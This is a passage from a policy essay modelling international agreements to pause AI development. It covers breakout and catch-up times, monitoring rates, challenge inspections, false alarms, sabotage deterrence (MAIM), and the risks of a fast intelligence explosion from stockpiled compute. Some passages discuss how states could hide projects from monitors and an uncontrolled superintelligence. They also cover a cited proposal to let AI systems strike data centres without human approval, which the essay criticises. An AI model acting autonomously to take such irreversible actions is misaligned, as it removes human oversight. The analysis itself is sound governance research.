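A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. No agreement is possible at the baseline cost. At half that cost, an agreement could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

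The real case may be closer to the middle of the table than the top. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected China to stay only three to six months behind with about a fifth of America's compute. That share would give China 45% of the leader's research speed, close to the third row, where the agreement lasts two and a half months. At half the monitoring cost, the agreement would last until about month 18. The AI Futures Project noted that progress depends on how much compute a single project has, so China could narrow the gap by concentrating its chips while America's are divided among several companies.

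If the two countries start out equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the violator ahead. A finding of a violation can therefore come in time only if a small lead does little harm. Suppose a breakout becomes decisive once it has made as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in the first 12 months. Cooperation could then last until month 12.4. If six months of such progress were decisive, cooperation could never start.

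### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

Monitoring just strong enough to deter a government from attempting a breakout will usually fail to stop one that tries anyway. At that threshold, the chance of escaping detection throughout the window is e^(−0.383), or 68%.

Preventing a breakout requires much more monitoring. To keep a breakout's chance of success at or below a chosen level β, monitors need a detection rate of at least ln(1/β) ÷ w.

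| Chance that a secret advance succeeds | Rate needed at the start | After one year of pause | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (just enough to deter) | 3.2% a month | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 5.8% a month | 8.1% | 12% |
| 10% | 19% a month | 27% | 40% |
| 1% | 38% a month | 53% | 80% |

The countries in Gan's example would pay for a detection rate of at most 5.6% a month. Even at the start of the pause, when the window for detection is longest, a secret advance would still have a 51% chance of success. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries would pay for twice the detection rate, which would cut that chance to 26%.

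Deterrence may be enough against a government that weighs its options as the model supposes, but it may fail against leaders who underestimate the monitoring or care more about control than their rivals believe. If there were a 10% chance that such leaders were in charge, monitoring at the threshold would leave a 6.8% chance of a successful breakout. That risk could be tolerable if success meant a temporary advantage, but it would hardly be tolerable if success meant permanent domination or a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

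A government that insists on preventing every possible breakout may find that no affordable monitoring satisfies it. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) concludes from nuclear history that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. This is good advice when a missed violation would leave time to recover, but it is harder to follow with AI because recovery from the worst case might be impossible.

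### Where the model is weak

No evidence supports the payoffs, as Gan acknowledges, and the results are sensitive to them. If both countries valued control at 8 instead of 4, the temptation would rise from 0.383 to 0.693, the shortest workable window would be 8.9 months, and cooperation would end at about month 11. If they valued control at 2, a successful breakout would be worth no more than cooperation, so there would be no temptation to deter. If the stakes were unequal, with the leader expecting 55% of the control after a race, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8.

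Overtaking the leader's frozen model may not be decisive, even in the baseline. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen model after a year, but then has nobody to borrow from and slows sharply. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. If the winner is whoever finishes first, this breakout fails even without monitoring. Gan's response window therefore matters only if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary lead, such as a crippling cyberattack.

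That example also shows how dangerous a restart could be. After 36 months the leader has 64 times as much compute, and it covers in 3.6 months what would have taken 18. The AI Futures Project warns in its post on pacing that compute kept out of AI development could cause a very fast takeoff when an international agreement ends. Safety research during the pause would reduce the risk at each stage, but there would be much less time to notice and correct a problem.

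The leader might therefore decide not to respond. Gan assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race when setting the payoffs, but the risk is 75% for full-speed development in the AI Futures Project's example and 80% in Gan's simulation with both countries racing. At 80%, restarting would recover only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 of expected control, less than the extra 0.6 the leader would lose by developing AI again. The leader would do better to keep waiting, so its threat to restart would be empty and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower.

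Safety research makes a race less deadly as the pause goes on, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. With these risks and the baseline monitoring cost, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. An agreement would need another deterrent for its first six months. If full-speed development carried a lower risk of 25%, the threat would be credible from the start, but the countries would have less reason to cooperate. They would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately, or after 5.3 months if it cost half as much.

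Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. A real finding might rest on secret intelligence that the accused government denies. False findings could be as harmful as missed ones, because the response in the model is to resume the race. If monitors wrongly accused a compliant country at a rate of 1% a month and its rival always responded, a 36-month pause would have a 30% chance of collapsing because of a false accusation. A second check would reduce this risk, but each month it took would leave one less month to respond.

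Even good records may leave room for dispute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that robust audits could limit the error in AI companies' compute accounts to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. If a company hid 6% of its compute within that margin and used it for forbidden research, then by Gan's square-root rule it could progress at about a third of the speed of a full-speed developer, which puts 50% of its compute into such research. Other governments would therefore be unlikely to accept a finding based on accounts alone unless the discrepancy exceeded about 6%.

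In the model, the leader's window also stays constant at 12 months, although the leader could cheat too. If the leader's secret programme benefited from growing compute and became decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the follower would have less and less time to respond. The agreement would then last until month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

### Keeping the window open

One remedy is a detection standard that tightens over time. If a response takes one month, monitors would have to find a secret advance within 11 months at the start of the pause, 7.6 months one year in, and 4.7 months two years in. To deter a breakout, they would need to raise the monitoring rate from 3.5% a month to 8.1% over those two years. The parties could agree on this schedule in advance and plan for the extra staff and equipment, but they would still have to be willing to pay for them.

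The parties could instead schedule an earlier restart. Once the time left in the pause is shorter than the catch-up time, the follower can no longer match the leader before it resumes. The parties could therefore agree to a series of short pauses, as long as they renewed each one only after checking that their monitoring was still good enough. Gan does not model renewals. Renewals might make cooperation easier by giving both sides more to lose, but each one would also give them a chance to walk away.

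Cooperation would last longer if it were worth more. Gan considers an agreement that requires both countries to do the same amount of safety research and verifies that they do. In the simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by 32%. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game raises the payoff from cooperation to 2.6 and extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Even if monitoring cost up to 27% more, the agreement would still last longer than in the main example.

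A longer catch-up time would also help. It rises from 12 months to 14.9 if the follower borrows knowledge at half the rate, and to 13.5 if the follower's own research is a quarter slower. Better security could reduce borrowing, but Plan A's public research would increase it.

In Gan's model, freezing the number of chips would stop the catch-up time from shrinking, because the follower's research would no longer speed up during the pause. Plan A instead lets declared compute grow so that any hidden stock becomes a smaller share of the total. A freeze limits what a state could do by secretly using its declared data centres, while growth makes it harder for a hidden project to keep up with permitted ones. If monitors can watch declared sites much more closely than they can search for hidden ones, growth may be the safer choice, unless a state expels the inspectors and keeps all the new chips.

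## What to do when a violation is found

A project can continue after an alarm while someone asks the accused state for an explanation, inspectors reach the site, governments decide what to do, and their measures take effect. If the alarm is strong enough to act on, all of this time counts as response delay. If governments insist on an inspection first, some of it counts as detection delay instead, but it uses up the same breakout time.

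### From an alarm to an effect

The 2015 Iran deal set deadlines for most of these steps. When inspectors suspected secret nuclear work at an undeclared site, they first asked Iran to explain, with no time limit. If the answer did not satisfy them, they could request access, and Iran had 14 days to agree on terms. A commission of the deal's eight participants then had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to comply, for a total of 24 days. Five votes were enough, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access by voting together.

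Critics in Washington thought the Iran nuclear deal's limit of 24 days for delaying an inspection was far too long. Defenders replied that traces of uranium would survive a clean-up. That reply does not apply to AI, because a training run leaves no such trace, and 10,000 H100-equivalents can complete 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

Restoring sanctions took longer, up to 65 days. A complaint went to the commission for 15 days, to foreign ministers or an advisory board for another 15, and back to the commission for five. The complaining country could then notify the UN Security Council. Unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, they returned automatically, so a veto could not block them.

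Governments were slow to use the nuclear deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019. Britain, France and Germany opened a complaint in January 2020 but did not pursue it for more than five years. They notified the Security Council in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

Scher and colleagues set much tighter deadlines in their draft agreement.

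| Step | Iran deal | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | No deadline | 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, 5 days to answer it |
| Access | 24 days from the request | 24 hours from the Executive Council's decision |
| Political decision | Up to 35 days | No deadline |
| Effect | Sanctions return 30 days after notice to the Security Council | Depends on the measure |

While a site's owner prepares to admit inspectors, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Both the accused state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors. No state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, so the parties could not use them to search for hidden sites at random.

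In principle, inspectors could arrive six days after a complaint, plus however long the Executive Council takes to decide. But the Council decides by consensus, and both the United States and China sit on it, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the treaty banning chemical weapons, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote against it within 12 hours.

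The veto is a serious flaw because the draft lets a state use force without the Council's permission. A state that could not get an inspection would have to choose between doing nothing and attacking on unconfirmed evidence. The chemical weapons rule would remove that problem.

Nuclear history gives little reason to expect governments to act within days.

| Case | Finding | Response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
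| North Korea's plutonium | February 1993: inspectors demand access to two suspected waste sites | October 1994: a deal freezes the programme | 20 months |
| North Korea's uranium enrichment | October 2002: American accusation | November 2002: the United States and its partners decide to stop fuel deliveries | 1 month |
| | | October 2006: UN sanctions, after a nuclear test | 4 years |
| Iran's Natanz plant | February 2003: inspectors visit | October 2003: Iran agrees to suspend enrichment | 8 months |
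| | | December 2006: UN sanctions | 46 months |
| Syria's Al Kibar reactor | Spring 2007: photographs of the interior | September 2007: Israel bombs it | About 5 months |
| Iran's Fordow plant | September 2009: Western leaders reveal it | June 2010: further UN sanctions | 9 months |
| | | June 2025: the United States bombs it | Nearly 16 years |

Political decisions took up most of this time. American intelligence agencies were confident that Al Kibar was a reactor, but much less confident that it was part of a weapons programme, and President Bush declined to bomb it. Israel then bombed it alone. Israel had a deadline because bombing the reactor after it started up could have spread radioactive material.

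The quickest response in the table, stopping fuel deliveries to North Korea, probably made things worse. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its plutonium programme and tested a bomb within four years. It showed American visitors a finished enrichment plant in November 2010, but the Security Council imposed no new sanctions until January 2013, and those were a response to a rocket launch.

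Governments might respond faster to an AI violation if they believed they had only weeks. In the nuclear cases they usually had years, so waiting was less dangerous. But every response in the table except the fuel cut-off took longer than the 60 days assumed in the earlier example of a 290-day run.

### The possible answers

The available measures differ in how fast they work and how much harm they do if the alarm is false. The times below are rough judgments, counted from the decision to act.

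| Measure | Time to take effect | Can governments undo it? | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Days | Yes, apart from any secrets exposed | Small |
| Switching off declared chips | Minutes to days | Yes | Lost computing |
| Cutting off new chips and cloud access | At once for rented chips, years for chips already in hand | Yes | Lost trade |
| Sanctions | Months to years | Mostly | Economic damage on both sides |
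| Resuming one's own development | Months | No, because the models and methods remain | A needless race |
| Sabotage | Days to months, if prepared in advance | Partly | Damage, and perhaps retaliation |
| Military strikes | Hours to days | No | Deaths, and perhaps a war |

A government's choice of response is limited by what it knows about the violation. If inspectors catch a forbidden run in a declared data centre, switching off the chips is the obvious first step. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the owner must power chips down whenever inspectors cannot verify their use. Scher and colleagues also envisage a way for the Executive Council to disable chips remotely. In Plan A, American chips would work only while they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States.

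None of this would stop a hidden data centre, because its chips would not be part of the scheme. An embargo on new chips would take years to hurt the project, since it would already have its hardware. If other governments know where the site is, they can demand entry, sabotage it or bomb it. If they know only that it exists, they can only put pressure on the state behind it or restart their own programmes, which is the response in Gan's model.

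Sabotage might damage the power and cooling equipment, or corrupt a training run so that it produces a poor model. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel reportedly created. It destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A state that knows it is under attack can also check its work more carefully, so the same method may not succeed twice.

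A strike is more certain to destroy the chips but may still come too late. If the project has finished training and copied the weights elsewhere, the finished model will survive the bombing of the data centre, which will only destroy the chips that would have trained the next one.

Scher and colleagues call sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes "Protective Actions". They would allow a state to use them as a last resort, in proportion to the threat, when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the state should first try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

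The attacking state would have to say publicly, as soon as security allowed, what it was targeting and what would make it stop. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards. In return, the other parties would agree not to treat a justified action as aggression or to retaliate. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think the threat deters better if everyone understands it. But a government whose lawful data centre had just been bombed by mistake would have little reason to keep its promise not to retaliate, and under the draft's terms it could dispute that the action was justified.

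The draft also prepares for these measures in peacetime by requiring clusters to be in a limited number of places, each within 12 hours' travel of an international airport. This helps inspectors and also makes the chips easier to disable.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten each other's AI projects even without an agreement, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower its rivals, perhaps even neutralise their nuclear weapons, and that the rivals would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system. The rivals would therefore act to disable the project, which they could do because large data centres are hard to protect. A state that expected this would have less reason to start such a project.

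The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to take revenge after an attack. They might begin with spying and covert tampering, escalate to open cyberattacks, and finally strike data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on these steps in advance, keep data centres away from cities, and develop ways to tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones.

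All of this requires states to see what their rivals are doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress if better methods matter more than hardware, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed comparatively little hardware. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for intelligence services to track, since they have to watch many laboratories at once. Spying could itself provoke a crisis, because an agent who can judge a rival's progress can probably steal its methods too.

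Arnold thinks errors in either direction could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might fail to notice a new model design until it was too late. Each side would know that the other was guessing, which would give both a reason to strike first.

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival crosses it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that sabotage may not stop a rival's progress, which would make the threat of sabotage less believable.

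Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that racing to superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts their proposals. Rivals would be frightened and badly informed anyway, they argue, and agreed steps and better verification would make a panicked attack less likely. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact red line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the power grid to test the threat.

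Hendrycks and Khoja name one activity as clearly worth deterring: AI research that runs without human involvement. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years in most projections. If it did prove too fast, they would set the limit at an earlier stage and rely on verification to enforce it.

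Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a separate objection about incentives. A state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or has it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage does little to discourage it from trying. If sabotage works 80% of the time and carries no further penalty, a violator still has a one in five chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the violator would have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to stop would justify harsher measures. That is plausible, but it means the deterrent includes the prospect of a wider conflict as well as the loss of some computers.

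The reply to Arnold is right that poor information would also be dangerous without MAIM, but it does not show that states would have enough information for MAIM to work. Inspections and declared data centres could supply much of what is missing, so the threat of sabotage is more credible as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one. The threat would still be weak against a hidden site, which a saboteur would have to find first.

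For sabotage to remain possible, security would also have to be weak enough for governments to watch and disrupt each other's projects, yet strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Tighter security would lengthen the warning time by reducing the theft of methods, but it would make sabotage harder.

### Acting on an uncertain alarm

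Suppose a government believes there is a 5% chance that its rival has a secret project. In any quarter, the government's intelligence service has a 60% chance of raising an alarm if the project exists and a 5% chance if it does not. Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve a real project, and 30 of those would produce an alarm. The other 950 would produce about 48 false alarms. Only about 39% of alarms would therefore be correct.

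A challenge inspection would help. We assume that it would confirm 80% of real projects and wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms, regardless of what caused the alarm.

| Chance of a project before the alarm | After the alarm | If an inspection confirms it | If an inspection finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 66% | 2% |
| 5% | 39% | 91% | 12% |
| 20% | 75% | 98% | 39% |

The probability that a confirmed alarm is true depends heavily on the initial belief, which nobody can measure. Two honest analysts with the same evidence could put that probability at 66% and 98%. An inspection that found nothing would not fully clear the accused state either, since inspectors might have missed something or gone to the wrong building.

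How certain a government needs to be depends on what it means to do. If a mistaken response does harm C and a justified one prevents harm B, acting is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is true exceeds:

C ÷ (C + B)

If switching off the rival's declared chips for a week would do a fiftieth of the harm it would prevent in a real breakout, the government should do so when the probability of a breakout is above about 2%. If a mistaken air strike would do as much harm as a justified one prevents, the government should strike only when that probability is above 50%. In the 5% example, the first alarm would justify the shutdown but not the strike. A confirmed alarm would justify either, though the government should still prefer the milder measure if it would work.

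A breakout time of one year leaves the parties time to inspect, argue and try sanctions, but if it is two weeks, even the 24-day access rule is too slow, and they would have to agree beforehand on what happens after an alarm. An automatic response is the fastest arrangement because it requires no political decision, but it also leaves no chance to notice a mistake before acting.

If two honest countries monitor each other, and each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm every quarter, there will be a false alarm about every two and a half years. If a single alarm were enough to trigger a response, a false one would almost certainly do so during the 11 years of Plan A's deal. Also requiring an independent check with a 5% error rate would reduce false triggers to one in 50 years, but there would still be about a 20% chance of one during the deal.

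An automatic response gives no one the chance to catch a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a malfunction. He was right, and investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected from clouds.

An alarm about AI would be harder to interpret than one about nuclear missiles. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan points out that nuclear powers have radar to show whether missiles are in the air, while an AI alarm might depend on a panel of experts who often disagree. The critic also fears that a country whose economy depended less on AI chips could falsely claim a violation and destroy everyone's chips to gain an advantage. One of the plan's authors replied that they had considered more formal procedures for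 settling disputes and would welcome a better proposal, but that even their loose arrangement would improve on the present situation.

A sensible compromise is to automate only the responses that governments can undo. If chips stop unless both sides renew their permission, computing halts while governments are undecided, and a violator does not gain more days to work. At the false-alarm rate above, a one-week shutdown after each alarm would reduce each year's computing by about 0.8%. Sanctions, sabotage and strikes could wait for an inspection and a human decision. This approach requires a shut-off that the owner cannot bypass, which current chips lack, and it works only if the violation is in a declared data centre.

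### Keeping the chips or dismantling them

Governments could avoid much of this pressure if they lengthened the window, either by adding declared chips, as in Plan A, or by dismantling chips and their supply chain. Scher and colleagues rejected dismantling mainly because they think monitoring can work while preserving the benefits of existing AI.

Plan A's growing stock of chips would make an open breakout much faster, an objection Tom Davidson raises in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026). Under the plan, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the parties restrict which methods developers may use. Davidson assumes each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the added compute would therefore take about two weeks if the deal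 collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

The result depends heavily on the assumed speed-up. The table uses the same range of estimates as the earlier section on hidden projects, from Gan's square root to the eightfold upper figure. Those estimates are for cuts in compute, so applying them to increases is a further guess.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | A one-year explosion in 2033 | In 2040 |
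|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold (Gan's square root) | 37 days | 4 days |
| 3.5-fold | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5-fold (Davidson) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6-fold | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8-fold | 6 days | 2 hours |

The shortest times are hard to believe because some work takes time however many chips are available, as a reader commenting on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out. More computers will not speed up an experiment that takes a week to give a result. If 5% of the year's work, or 18 days, cannot be hurried, the explosion would take 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040 on Davidson's figures. Both times are less alarming than 14 hours, but still shorter than nearly every response time in the nuclear record.

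The stockpile also contains methods, not just compute. Plan A's public research would include methods that the parties had banned as too dangerous to use, and a violator could adopt all of them at once. More countries would be able to try this as they acquired large data centres.

The AI Futures Project proposes keeping each power's data centres within the other's reach, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Davidson has three doubts about this. Detection might take days, and by then the violator could have copied its weights and methods elsewhere. The violator might also disable the shut-off on its chips and send troops to defend the data centres.

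The greatest doubt is whether anyone would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which might make up most of both economies by the 2030s, because the violator could otherwise rebuild quickly. Carrying out the threat would certainly cause heavy losses, while a new president or a divided leadership might question the danger it was meant to avert.

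China might even end up weaker than before. In Plan A, each country also keeps some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. Davidson calculates that destroying all the other chips would cut China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth. China would then have to trust the United States not to race ahead.

Davidson suggests overcoming hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would automate the least reversible measure available. Even the 20% risk of a mistaken trigger in the example above would be intolerable if a mistake destroyed most of the economy.

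How much risk the idle chips add depends on how dangerous AI would have been without them. Davidson notes that if an uncontrolled race would almost certainly end in human extinction, making it a hundred times faster cannot add much risk. But if the risk were 10%, and a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, the extra compute could make the world much less safe. The AI Futures Project is closer to the view that extinction is almost certain, which partly explains why it accepts the danger.

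Even so, a follow-up post to *Plan A* by Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, lists Davidson's concern among the reasons to work out a version that limits compute instead of methods. Larsen adds that this version would be easier to enforce. The options then look roughly like this, if an explosion with the chips of 2030 would take a year:

| Policy | Open breakout | Hidden project |
|---|---|---|
| Keep declared chips and add many more | Weeks or less by 2033 | Falls further behind as declared compute grows |
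| Keep declared chips but stop adding | About a year, and less as methods improve | Keeps its share of the world's compute, and gains if methods leak |
| Dismantle chips and factories | A decade or more | Could be ahead of everyone, though it could not replace its chips |

Growth is therefore the better choice only if governments can reliably shut down declared data centres within days. They have never had to respond that fast to a breach of an arms agreement. Dismantling would let them respond more slowly, but they would have to search much more thoroughly for hidden chips. It would also mean giving up most of AI's economic benefits, which few governments would accept unless they were very frightened.

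A limit on chip production would be a compromise. Scher and colleagues' draft already lets the Executive Council cap annual output at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest expansion, so that no party can build up a reserve for a breakout. The parties could test their shut-off mechanisms on a few data centres first, and raise the cap as they gained confidence in them.

Davidson leans towards starting in a similar way, with a freeze on hardware and slow, supervised improvement in methods. If that went badly, the parties could switch to adding chips, whereas adding chips first would be hard to reverse because nobody would want to destroy valuable data centres. But methods leak to hidden projects, and the resulting AIs might be harder to understand than larger models trained in familiar ways. Davidson is unsure which course is safer.
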